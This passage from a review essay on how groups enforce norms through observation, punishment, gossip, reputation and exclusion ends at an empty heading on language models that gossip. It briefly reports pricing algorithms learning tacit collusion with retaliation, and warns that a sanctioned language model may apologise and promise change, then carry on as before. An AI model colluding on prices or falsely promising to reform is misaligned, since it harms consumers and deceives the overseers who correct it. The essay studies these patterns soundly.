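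The effect need not be good for anyone. Castelfranchi gives littering as an example of behaviour that spreads through such loops. People who see rubbish on the ground infer that nobody minds, so the pressure is toward leaving more. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, adds that spontaneous order systematically favours powerful agents. If one family owns the only ice house on the lake, the others may avoid quarrelling with it because they need ice. They don't mean to exempt the family from the catch limit, but they will complain less when it takes too many fish, and everybody else will have fewer to catch.

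### Evidence on being watched

The example of the passers-by depends on the assumption that people break fewer norms when others are around. Much of the research on this uses pictures of eyes instead of real observers, because pictures are cheap and easy to vary.

Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, ran an early study in a university coffee room where people were supposed to pay for their drinks by putting money in a box. The researchers alternated the picture above the price list each week between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

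Later evidence is mixed. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) combined experiments on generosity and found that eyes had no reliable effect on how much people gave or whether they gave at all. In *Do "watching eyes" influence antisocial behavior?*, Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) found that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35% across 15 experiments. If 20 out of 100 people would normally drop litter, about 13 would do so in front of the eyes.

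Both results can be right. Giving money to a stranger in a laboratory is generous, but often no norm clearly requires it, while most people know that they shouldn't steal or litter. The analysis of antisocial behaviour is therefore more relevant to conformity. Still, 15 experiments are not many, and a few unpublished failures could shrink the effect considerably.

Even when monitoring reduces violations in one place, it may do so partly by moving them elsewhere. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *"Cycle thieves, we are watching you"*, put up signs with eyes and a warning to thieves at some of the bicycle racks on a university campus. Thefts fell by 62% at those racks and rose by 65% at the others. Evening walkers might similarly protect their own street by pushing violations onto a quieter one nearby.

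Studies that use pictures in place of real observers may understate the effect of being watched, because a picture can't report anyone to the police. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 studies and found that people behaved somewhat better towards others when someone could observe them. The correlation was about 0.14, so being observed explained about 2% of the variation in behaviour. *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Welsh and Farrington, 2009) found that security cameras, which are installed to control behaviour, reduced crime by 16% on average, mostly because of large reductions in car parks.

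Passers-by probably deter some violations, though fewer than the early coffee-room result suggested. But all these studies measure only how observers affect the people they observe. To show that deterrence is a function of walking to the bakery, a researcher would also have to show that a drop in thefts leads more people to walk there again.

### Punishment in biology

Biologists can't ask animals about their intentions, so they define punishment by its effects. In *Punishment in animal societies* (1995), Clutton-Brock and Parker describe an animal as punishing when it responds to another that has lowered its fitness (its success in surviving and reproducing) by lowering the offender's fitness in return, in a way that discourages or prevents a repeat.

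This definition is wider than deterrent punishment among cognitive agents, because the punisher doesn't need to intend to prevent a repeat. Revenge counts if it happens to discourage the offender. The definition also doesn't mention norms. A dominant monkey that attacks a subordinate for taking food is punishing it, even if the food belonged to nobody and the dominant monkey takes whatever it likes. Evidence that animals punish each other therefore doesn't by itself show that they enforce norms.

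Plants can react similarly without any beliefs. Soybeans house bacteria in their roots that supply them with nitrogen. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) replaced the nitrogen around some roots with argon, so the bacteria there had none to supply. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as much as the others, apparently because the plant gave them less oxygen. Both reactions have a function, and natural selection can maintain the plant's in the way that reinforced beliefs maintain the neighbour's shouting.

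Avoiding a bad partner also harms the partner, but the avoider gains at once. Suppose the fifth fisher keeps borrowing a neighbour's bait and never replaces it, which costs her the equivalent of two fish a day. If she stops lending, she is two fish a day better off whatever the fisher does next. If she cuts the fisher's net instead, she loses an afternoon's work, worth perhaps four fish, and gets nothing back unless the fisher reforms. If reform would bring her one extra fish a day for 20 days, and p is the probability that cutting the net causes it, then cutting pays only when

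20p > 4, or p > 20%.

An agent benefits from avoiding another even when p is zero. Raihani, Thornton and Bshary (2012, *Punishment and cooperation in nature*) therefore distinguish punishment, which at first leaves the punisher worse off, from responses that benefit the agent immediately. The fisher who can no longer borrow bait may well reform, but the neighbour's refusal to lend it is not evidence that she wanted the fisher to reform.

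### Telling intention from function

In the 2014 paper, Castelfranchi uses a heating system to explain the difference between a goal and a function. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting, say 20 degrees, and turns on the boiler when the room is too cold. Reaching 20 degrees is a goal of the system. Engineers also designed the system to waste little fuel, but nothing in it measures waste, so if someone leaves a window open, the boiler will burn fuel all day. Castelfranchi calls saving fuel a "pseudo-goal", because the system only works as if it had that goal.

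Researchers can test people in the same way, by changing the situation so that a supposed goal and the ordinary behaviour come apart.

| What changes | A neighbour who is defending the limit | A victim who shouts because it hurts | A passer-by on the way to the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops having any effect on violations | Gives up or tries something else | Still shouts when hurt | Still buys bread |
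| The offender doesn't understand what the reaction was about | Explains | Doesn't mind | Has nothing to explain |
| An easier way to prevent violations becomes available | Uses it | Still shouts when hurt | Still buys bread |

Whether the agent stops when the effect fails is the least reliable of these tests. An agent with an aim may persist anyway, as a stubborn neighbour may complain for years without success. Behaviour sustained by its function also weakens once the effect disappears, because nothing reinforces it any more. How quickly the behaviour changes is more informative. An agent with an aim can stop as soon as it learns that the aim is out of reach, while functional pressure fades only after the feedback loop has failed several times.

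If punishers care whether the target understands why they are being punished, that is good evidence that they intend to communicate. Punishers who only want to deter would fail this test, even though they act deliberately. Molnar and colleagues' experiment suggested that punishers who want to be understood don't always want to control the target.

The best test is probably whether the agent chooses another means, because this can also detect a case between intention and function. Castelfranchi's 2022 paper describes this case, in which an agent has learned a behaviour through reward and expects its result, but the result is not a goal. A driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down without planning it. Similarly, a neighbour might shout from habit and expect the relief that usually follows. If no relief came, she would be frustrated, much like someone whose plan had failed.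 But only a neighbour with a goal would look for a better method, because someone with a goal starts from the result and looks for an action that will produce it. The same question applies to enforcement that software agents learn by reinforcement.

### Norms by recognition or by behaviour

Castelfranchi holds that people can serve a social function without understanding it, but that a norm works as a norm only if they recognise it as one. Other researchers define norms by behaviour alone and would say that some purely functional pressures are enough to maintain a norm.

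The argument for recognition runs roughly as follows:

1. What a group does depends on what its members do, which depends on what they believe and want.
2. A norm is meant to give agents a goal that they did not already have, and to give it to them because it is a norm.
3. An agent can acquire a goal for that reason only if it recognises the norm as a norm, and not as a favour or a threat.
4. Behaviour that matches a norm by accident, or for some unrelated reason, therefore does not satisfy it.
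5. So pressure that makes agents behave alike without any such recognition is not yet the working of a norm.

Conte and Castelfranchi apply this to shared habits in *From conventions to prescriptions. Towards an integrated view of norms*. They argue that a regularity gives rise to a normative belief only if, and only as long as, people believe that the community prescribes it. No authority has to issue the norm. It would be enough for everyone on the lake to believe that the others demanded a limit of ten, even if nobody had ever proposed one.

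The behavioural argument starts from a problem in research:

1. A pattern of behaviour in a group is one thing, and the psychology that produces it is another.
2. Researchers disagree about which psychology norms require.
3. If a pattern counts as a norm only when the right psychology produces it, nobody can settle whether a group has norms until that disagreement ends.
4. Norms differ from other patterns in how members of the group react when somebody conforms or fails to, and observers can see these reactions.
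5. So researchers should first identify norms by such reactions, and then investigate what produces them.

Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, show that theorists seriously disagree about what following a norm requires. Some think it requires a mental representation of a rule. Others think it requires a particular kind of feeling, a motive to conform for its own sake, beliefs about what other people expect, or a capacity for shared goals. An experiment proving that chimpanzees represent rules would convince the first group that chimpanzees follow norms, but would be irrelevant to those who define norms by feelings and insufficient for those who require shared goals.

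Westra and Andrews use "normative regularity" to mean an observable pattern of conformity within a community, maintained by social reactions that may be rewards or penalties. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) applies the definition to Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat whatever nutrients they find. A cricket that leaves the march risks being eaten by the others. The hungry crickets behind it keep the swarm moving, though presumably none of them has any view about marching. Andrews and colleagues accept this as a normative regularity. They want to start with a permissive definition so that researchers don't rule out unfamiliar mechanisms before studying them.

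Castelfranchi's definition implies that the crickets have no norm, because no cricket recognises one. Most people would probably agree. But the definition is difficult to apply to infants and animals whose minds are hard to study, because it may be impossible to find out whether they recognise anything as a norm.

The definitions also differ on norms that people recognise but rarely follow. A seat belt rule that most drivers ignore is a norm on Castelfranchi's account but not a normative regularity, because there is no pattern of conformity to maintain. So neither definition covers every case that the other does.

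Cecilia Heyes takes a position between them in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023). She holds that compliance and enforcement are enough for "implicit" normativity, while "explicit" normativity also requires commentary on norms, and therefore language. If newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys adopted the local diet because the others rewarded it, this functional pressure would be enough for implicit normativity, even if the others did not intend to change what the newcomers ate.

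### Three tests for any group of agents

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) extends the behavioural approach to AI. Language models produce behaviour very differently from people, so a search for human psychology in them would find only the norms that depend on what models and people have in common. Anagnou and Salge instead propose three tests that require no knowledge of what happens inside the agents.

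- **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more alike across the group? If five fishers go from catching 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 fish to catching 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the variance of their catches falls from 18 to 0.4.
- **Social maintenance.** Does the regularity disappear when agents can no longer reward or penalise one another? This presupposes that they can affect one another, that they act as if they had something at stake, and that others can improve or worsen it.
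- **Multiple equilibria.** If the same kind of group starts again under similar conditions, can it settle on something different?

Only a pattern that passes all three tests is a norm. A pattern that passes the regularity test but that agents never socially maintained is "environmental scaffolding", as when animals all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape. If agents do maintain the pattern but every group ends up with the same one, it is "social scaffolding".

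Correlated actions can be mistaken for interaction. Suppose storms keep two boats ashore on half of all days, and both boats go out on the other days. What one boat did reveals what the other did, so their actions share one bit of information, although neither boat affects the other. Where experimenters can intervene, Anagnou and Salge therefore measure whether changing one agent's action changes another's. In this example they would find no effect, because keeping one boat ashore on a calm day would not stop the other from going out.

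The test for multiple equilibria is there because norms are partly arbitrary. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the crop between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but these terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a bad harvest may explain why people share crops, but it doesn't determine how much each side gets.

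### Trading speed

Financial firms compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Anagnou and Salge take an example from Budish, Cramton and Shim's *The high-frequency trading arms race* (2015). A new cable cut the round trip for a message between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links then cut it to 8.5, which made the cable obsolete.

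This race passes the regularity test because firms converge on the fastest available technology. It also passes the maintenance test because each firm's speed reduces its rivals' profits, and no firm would pay for such speed without rivals. Budish and colleagues argue that the race would disappear if exchanges collected orders for a short interval and then processed them together.

But the race for speed fails the test for multiple equilibria. If all the firms in a market held back, the first one to invest in speed would win, and the others would have no way to punish it. Every such market therefore races toward the same limit, so the race is social scaffolding. It also looks very much like a function in Castelfranchi's sense. In pursuing profit, each firm unintentionally confirms its rivals' belief that they need to be faster, so they put the same pressure back on it.

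### Algorithmic price wars

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which pricing programs competed in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most, and could communicate only through the prices they set. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

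The researchers measured how far the programs had moved from competition toward monopoly with

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The result was typically between 70% and 90%. If competition would earn $100 and a monopoly $150, the programs earned between $135 and $145.

Prices became stable, and the temporary price wars gave each program a reason not to undercut the others. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs settled on different prices depending on their earlier interactions in the run. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with the speed race because the pricing programs can sanction one another and so sustain many different outcomes.

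The case for calling this a norm is weakest on the maintenance test. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that such programs may charge high prices because they stop experimenting too early and never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. In that case, prices would stay high even if neither program could retaliate, and the pattern would not be a norm. An experimenter could check this by removing the programs' memory of recent prices, which they need to respond to a price cut.

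### Naming games

In a naming game, pairs of agents try to choose the same name for something without agreeing on it beforehand. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play this game in populations of 24. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could see their own last five rounds. The researchers told them to collect as many points as possible but did not tell them that they belonged to a population.

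If a share s of the other agents use a certain name, an agent that picks it can expect

100s − 50(1 − s) = 150s − 50

points. At the start, with ten equally common names, this is −35 for every name. Once everyone else uses the same name, that name earns 100 and any other loses 50. An agent that deviates thus gives up 150 points, although its partner loses just as much and need not have any wish to discipline it. This is functional pressure in a very simple form.

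Each population reliably settled on one name, which varied between runs, though some names won more often. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared name is a norm, but their case for social maintenance rests on the rules of the game. Testing it would still require removing the points after a population had settled and seeing whether the name survived.

The result also depends on the size of the population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a version with two names in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. To simulate large populations, they replaced the models with simpler agents that chose names with the same probabilities. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same name. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the names.

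This is partly because chance matters less in large groups. Suppose each agent starts with a 52% chance of choosing name A over name B. The probability that A has a majority at the start is about 58% with 25 agents, 90% with 1,001, and more than 99.9% with 10,001. The actual process is more complicated because interaction can also create a preference that individual agents lack, or reverse one they have.

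Anagnou and Salge accept the consequence that the same kind of convention is a norm in a small population and social scaffolding in a large one. This seems odd, since the agents keep one another in line in the same way in both. The test for multiple equilibria is good at identifying arbitrary norms, but a norm doesn't have to be arbitrary. Every human group might arrive at some norms, such as a ban on killing fellow members without a reason. If no group could settle on anything else, the ban would fail the test, however strongly people enforced it.

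Another case shows why the maintenance test is needed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Conformity in large language models* that models often gave up a correct answer after reading that several other participants had chosen a wrong one. But the other participants were only lines of text and could not react to what the model did. Anagnou and Salge call the model's behaviour an "emulated regularity". People once maintained this kind of conformity among themselves, and the model learned it from their writing.

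### Whether the two camps disagree

The two definitions give different verdicts on most of these cases.

| Case | Norms require recognition | Norms must pass the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt rule that most drivers ignore | Norm | No regularity, so no norm |
| Trading speed race | No norm, since nobody prescribes speed | Social scaffolding |
| Algorithmic price wars | No norm, since the programs represent no prescription | Norm, if retaliation keeps prices high |
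| Naming game, small population | Convention, unless agents come to believe that the group prescribes the name | Norm |
| Naming game, population above the threshold | Convention, with the same exception | Social scaffolding |

Much of this disagreement is about the word "norm". Westra and Andrews separate explaining patterns in groups from analysing the mental capacity they call "ought-thought". Their definition helps researchers find patterns that a group maintains. Conte and Castelfranchi ask how an outside demand becomes one of the agent's goals. Researchers could use the three tests to find a pattern and then ask whether the agents recognise it as a norm. Anagnou and Salge also recommend looking for the mechanism once the tests have found a pattern.

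There is still disagreement about whether recognition can wait until that later stage. If recognition changes how agents behave, two groups with identical patterns and penalties may react differently to the same event. Suppose the village formally abolishes the limit of ten, but a few angry neighbours go on cutting nets after large catches. A fisher who stopped at ten only because nets were being cut has no reason to change. One who stopped because of the agreement no longer has that reason, and may start to see the net-cutters as the ones in the wrong.

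The pricing programs could not be used in such an experiment, because they respond only to prices. Language models could, because an experimenter can announce or repeal a rule without changing the rewards. The experimenter would have to measure what the models do afterwards and ignore what they say about it. As Anagnou and Salge warn, a language model may apologise and promise to change when sanctioned, then carry on as before.

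## Reputation, gossip and exclusion

A neighbour has to go near the fifth fisher to shout or cut a net. Gossip, which is talk about someone who is absent, can harm the fisher from a distance. Suppose the neighbour mentions the sixteen fish to the village boatbuilder, who was not at the lake that day, and the boatbuilder starts asking the fisher to pay in advance. The fisher is worse off, although the neighbour talked for only a minute.

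### Image and reputation

The boatbuilder knows only that somebody says the fisher took sixteen fish. Conte and Paolucci (2002) built a theory on the difference between knowing something about a person and knowing what others say, and *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) describes it in detail. An image is what one agent believes about another, for example that the fisher is unwilling to keep the limit. Reputation is what people in the group say about that agent, whether or not they believe it. Someone who thinks that John is a good dentist has an image of him, while someone who has only heard this knows his reputation and may still choose another dentist.

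The theory gives agents four roles. On the lake, the neighbour who counted the fish is the evaluator and the fifth fisher is the target. Everyone who depends on the fish stock is a beneficiary, because they gain when people keep to the limit. The boatbuilder becomes a gossiper by passing the story on. One agent can have several roles, but different agents can also fill each one. When parents complain about the quality of children's television, for example, the parents are evaluators, the broadcasters are targets and the children are beneficiaries.

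People can pass on gossip without believing it. The boatbuilder may doubt the story, because the fisher has always been honest about money, but still repeat it to the net-maker. The net-maker will be glad of the warning if the story is true, and the boatbuilder loses little if it is false. Sharing news also shows that the boatbuilder belongs to the village. Giardini and colleagues point out that gossipers may even pass on what they think is false to show that they belong.

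The boatbuilder also takes on less responsibility by reporting a reputation than by stating an image. If the boatbuilder says "The fisher took sixteen," a listener may ask how the boatbuilder knows. "People say the fisher took sixteen" is true as long as people say it, so the boatbuilder doesn't need evidence of how many fish the fisher took.

This makes gossip less accurate. A report of one sighting at dusk can reach twenty people without any of them checking it, and each may mistake the repetition for confirmation. The accused fisher will also struggle to answer the charge, because nobody admits to having made it.

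Gossip would not travel far if people repeated only what they had confirmed, so a community that relies on it has to tolerate some talk that the speaker can't vouch for. Giardini and colleagues cite a simulation by Pinyol and colleagues in which agents told each other only their own evaluations, and the exchange of information soon stopped.

### How gossip penalises

Gossip turns a violation into a loss for the violator in four steps:

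1. A neighbour sees the fifth fisher land sixteen fish.
2. The neighbour tells the boatbuilder, who did not see it.
3. The boatbuilder trusts the fisher less.
4. The boatbuilder withdraws something that the fisher wants, such as credit, help or a place in a crew.

Each step can fail. The boatbuilder may not believe the neighbour, or may believe the neighbour but need the fisher's business too much to act.

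When all the steps succeed, people lose little by imposing the penalty and may even gain. Suppose five villagers each refuse the fisher a favour that would have left the villager 1 unit worse off and the fisher 3 units better off. The fisher loses 15, and the villagers save 5 between them. With the fines common in public goods games, where the punisher gives up one token for every three that the target loses, the villagers would have lost 5 to impose the same penalty. As with other penalties that the target may not notice, the fisher is less likely to retaliate but also less likely to learn about the limit.

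Giardini and colleagues describe an early simulation, Sim-Norm, that tested whether gossip helps agents who follow a norm. Agents searched for food on a grid of 100 cells and could attack one another while eating. Some followed a norm against attacking agents that were eating their own food, while others, the cheaters, attacked anyone weaker than themselves. In mixed populations the norm followers did worse. Letting them remember who had cheated hardly helped, because they learned about cheaters only by meeting them. Their results improved significantly when they also told neighbours they believed to be norm followers about the cheaters they knew. When the two groups were equal in number, sharing this information roughly closed the gap between them.

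In that simulation, the same act protected the norm followers and penalised the cheaters. People may intend only one of these effects. A neighbour who says "Don't lend the fifth fisher your nets" may only want to save a friend's nets, and the fisher's loss is then a side effect. If that loss also leads the fisher to behave better, and the improvement encourages the neighbour to keep giving warnings, it is a functional pressure. The warning is a penalty only if the neighbour wants the fisher to lose something or to change.

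A neighbour's choice of listeners gives some evidence of their motive. Someone who wants to protect others will warn people who might lend the fisher nets, and has no reason to tell anyone else. Someone who wants to penalise the fisher will also tell people who own no nets, and will probably be pleased if the fisher hears about it.

### When helping pays

Withdrawing help can deter people only if a good reputation is worth more to them than what they give up to earn it. Biologists and economists study this as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, and third parties help them in return. The usual model is a donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b, and the two probably never meet again.

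Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, found that cooperation requires the chance q of knowing the other player's record to exceed c/b. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that everyone has helped in the past, and that donors help unless they know that the recipient has a record of refusing. A player who always helps pays c once and receives b once for each pair of turns, and so earns b − c. A player who always refuses pays nothing, but gets help only from donors who don't know the record, and so earns (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays if

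b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

If b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the record more than a third of the time.

| Chance that a donor knows the record | Earnings from always helping | Earnings from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

People in a village may know enough from what they have seen to get above the threshold, but people in a city probably need gossip.

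Nowak and Sigmund also simulated 100 players whose records everyone knew. Each player had an image score, which rose by one for every act of help and fell by one for every refusal. (In Conte and Paolucci's terms, this is closer to an undisputed reputation.) Each player's strategy was a number k, and the player helped anyone whose score was at least k. Successful strategies left more offspring. When help was worth ten times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, and players had only two or three interactions per lifetime, the whole population came to use k = 0, so players helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

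This outcome did not last once the researchers added occasional mutations. When nearly everyone cooperates, players who help indiscriminately do as well as those who check scores, and can spread by chance. Indiscriminate helpers are easy to exploit, so players who always refuse then spread. Eventually players who check scores drive out those who always refuse again, and the cycle repeats.

### The problem with punishing a defector

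Image scoring is flawed because it penalises people for refusing to help those with low scores. On the lake, the fifth fisher, whose score is low, asks a neighbour for help hauling in a boat. If the neighbour refuses, the neighbour's own score falls, because the score records the refusal but not the reason for it. The neighbour saves 1 by refusing but may lose help worth 3. A neighbour who cares about their own score should therefore help everyone, including the fifth fisher, but then nobody has a reason to avoid a low score.

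The problem gets worse when people make mistakes. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur, but that a "standing" strategy can. Under that strategy, a person loses a good reputation only by refusing to help someone who has one, so the neighbour can turn the fifth fisher away and keep a good reputation.

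Ohtsuki and Iwasa later searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. The rules they considered assign a donor a reputation based on what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's previous reputation. They found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what each rule prescribes. The table combines the eight rules.

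| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Verdict if the donor helps | Verdict if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Depends on the rule | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

The rules agree on five of the eight verdicts. Each of the other three can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. All eight let a good person refuse to help a bad one without becoming bad, which removes the flaw in image scoring. They also let a bad person become good again by helping a good one. They differ mainly in how they judge someone who helps a bad person. A neighbour who helps the fifth fisher stays in good standing under "simple standing" but becomes bad under "stern judging".

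These rules are very robust as long as everyone shares the same verdicts, even if some are wrong. Let μ be the chance that the group gives a person the opposite reputation to the one the rule prescribes. Helping a good person then earns a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and refusing earns one with probability μ. Glynatsi and colleagues show that under simple standing or stern judging, a good reputation is worth b in the long run. Helping therefore pays if

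(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds until a third of all verdicts are wrong. It is less clear whether people judge this way. Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people think refusing to help a defector is justified.

### When neighbours disagree

People rarely agree in all their judgments of one another. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model in effect needs a central authority to record everyone's conduct and assign reputations. This seriously limits the model as an explanation of how people manage without such an authority.

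Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated reputation without an authority to assign it. Each player kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. Bystanders saw 90% of interactions, and anyone who learned what a donor had done misread it 5% of the time.

One such mistake can spread even if nobody makes another and everyone applies the same rule correctly to what they believe. Suppose that Ben helps Clara, but Anna mistakenly thinks he refused. Anna now considers Ben bad and turns him down when he asks for help. The others still think well of Ben, so they consider Anna bad for refusing him. Anna believes her refusal was justified, so when the others refuse to help her, she considers them bad as well.

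Private errors harm stern judging most. If 5% of its verdicts were wrong but everyone shared them, 95% of people would be in good standing at any time and would get help when they asked. Hilbe and colleagues found that when errors were private but equally frequent, its users ended up assigning reputations at random. Under another of the leading eight, "judging", everyone came to think everyone else was bad.

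Hilbe and colleagues then let players switch among three strategies (one of the eight rules, always helping, and always refusing) by imitating those who earned more. Five of the rules could not sustain cooperation. Only "consistent standing" was common most of the time, at 89% when the benefit of help was five times its cost. This rule defines exactly one right action in every situation, and two people in bad standing can recover by helping each other. Even so, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

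*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes a possible remedy, which is to grade reputations rather than record only good or bad. If Anna marked Ben down only a little for one apparent refusal, she might still help him the next time, and the quarrel would never start.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest talk as another remedy. Their players never discussed what they had seen. If Clara had told Anna that Ben did help, the disagreement would have ended. But talk brings opinions together whether or not they are right, and once neighbours have discussed a sighting, their reports are no longer independent. The village has fewer feuds, but if its shared opinion of someone is wrong, that person has nobody left to turn to.

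### Gossip and ostracism in the laboratory

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues in which people relied on other players' reports when deciding whether to help, even when the reports were unreliable. This shows that gossip can substitute for observation, but it doesn't show that gossip raises cooperation when people can also free ride on a group.

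In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) tested this with 216 people who played three versions of the public goods game. In each round, four players had ten points each to keep or contribute, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided the total equally among the four. Players then moved to new groups and never met the same person twice within a version. In the gossip version, they could send a note about one member of their old group to that person's next partners. In the ostracism version, the recipients could also vote to exclude one person for a round, and two votes were enough.

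| Version | Average contribution over six rounds (out of 60) | First round (out of 10) | Trend over the six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | 4.9 | Fell |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 6.0 | Fell |
| Gossip and ostracism | 42.9 | 6.8 | Rose |

Players contributed more in the first round, before anyone had received a note or lost a vote, simply because they knew that others might talk about them or exclude them. The last column suggests that talk alone was not enough to keep contributions up. Feinberg and colleagues think that a note about a low contributor may even have discouraged the recipients, who had to play with that person anyway.

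Players used more than 80% of their chances to gossip, and wrote mostly about people who had given less than their group's average. Excluded players sat out 15% of rounds. When they returned, they contributed 2.9 points more than before their exclusion, while players nobody had excluded increased their contributions by 0.3. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, but by the sixth round groups in this version earned the most.

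In the experiment, groups never excluded anyone who had been the top contributor in their previous group. They therefore avoided the worst wrongful exclusions, but they may have made smaller mistakes. A player who gave seven points might get a bad note if the other three players gave ten each, but would look generous if they gave two each. The conditions also favoured accurate gossip, because gossipers had seen exact contributions and had little to gain by lying.

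The players' reasons for voting to exclude are less clear. Feinberg and colleagues describe exclusion as a way for cooperative people to avoid exploitation. But they lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 when a group shrank from four players to three, so each contributed point returned half a point to every player at both group sizes (2/4 = 1.5/3). Excluding someone who would have given nothing therefore left the others' payoffs unchanged, and excluding someone who would have given four points reduced each of their payoffs by two. Unless the players misunderstood this, they probably wanted to penalise free riders, or felt more willing to contribute once the free rider was gone.

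Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared free gossip with fines that cost the punisher one point for every three taken. The 265 participants played four rounds online. They contributed 7.4 points per round with gossip and 6.4 without it, a borderline significant difference. Fines had no significant overall effect on contributions. The effects on earnings were much clearer. Players who could gossip earned 64 points in total, compared with 56 for those who could not, while players who could fine others earned 55, compared with 65 for those who could not. In a later game with neither option, players who had been able to gossip were more trusting and returned more of what others entrusted to them. Four rounds may be too few for the benefits of fines to outweigh their costs, so the comparison somewhat favors gossip.

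Exclusion can also work without gossip if members know one another's records. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* cites an experiment by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues in which the option to ostracise raised contributions and, unlike fines, net earnings. Who controls entry also matters. In a simulation in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation collapsed when anyone could join a group, even though cooperative agents were free to stay away. It survived when a newcomer needed every member's approval, but under that rule a single member with a grudge could keep out an honest newcomer.

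### Malicious gossip and its remedies

People can gain a lot by lying when others act on gossip. For example, the easiest way for a fisher to get the best mooring on a lake may be to spread a false rumor that its current owner takes more fish than the rules allow.

The arithmetic of helping shows how much of this a group can tolerate. Suppose that a share f of potential helpers wrongly believe that an honest fisher is a cheat, and that nobody thinks worse of them for refusing to help. Honest fishers now get help, and also give it, only 1 − f of the time. Honesty still pays if

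(1 − f)(b − c) > (1 − q)b.

If b = 3, c = 1 and people recognise real cheats half the time, honest fishers earn more than cheats as long as f is below 25%. If people recognise real cheats 40% of the time, the limit falls to 10%. A group that is worse at detecting violations is therefore also more vulnerable to slander. Even below the limit, honest fishers lose some earnings. In the case with the 25% limit, for example, each earns 1.6 instead of 2 when f = 20%.

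More sceptical listeners can limit the influence of misleading reports. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), one agent repeatedly sent extreme praise of itself to three honest agents, which started with a low, a middling and a high opinion of it. Uncritical listeners were very susceptible to this propaganda, while critical ones had some resistance. But a listener who discounts every extreme report will also be slow to believe a true one about a serious offence.

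Listeners can be more selective if they judge the informant separately from the target. Giardini and colleagues describe Repage, a system that does this for software agents. Suppose a buyer hears from an unknown informant that a seller is very good. The buyer has no image of the informant, so it treats the report as uncertain and asks other agents about the informant. Three reply that the informant is reliable and three that it is not. The buyer now has an image of the informant, but still not enough information to decide. It could investigate the six agents as well, but at some point it has to trust somebody or take the risk of buying.

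The fishers on the lake may get most of the same benefit from a simpler rule, which is to ask "Did you see it yourself?" and take no action until somebody says yes. This turns a reputation back into an image held by a named person, so the others can question the speaker and blame anyone who lied. The rule would stop many false rumours, but also some true ones, since a witness who fears the fifth fisher may say nothing.

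None of these remedies protects people from being judged by their group's reputation. Giardini and colleagues mention a version of Sim-Norm by Hales in which agents applied what they heard about one agent to every member of its group. If villagers say that people from the north shore overfish, a north-shore fisher who always stops at ten loses standing because of what somebody else did. Sceptical listeners who check the story about the original offender will find that it is true, so their checking does not help this fisher.

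### Language models that gossip

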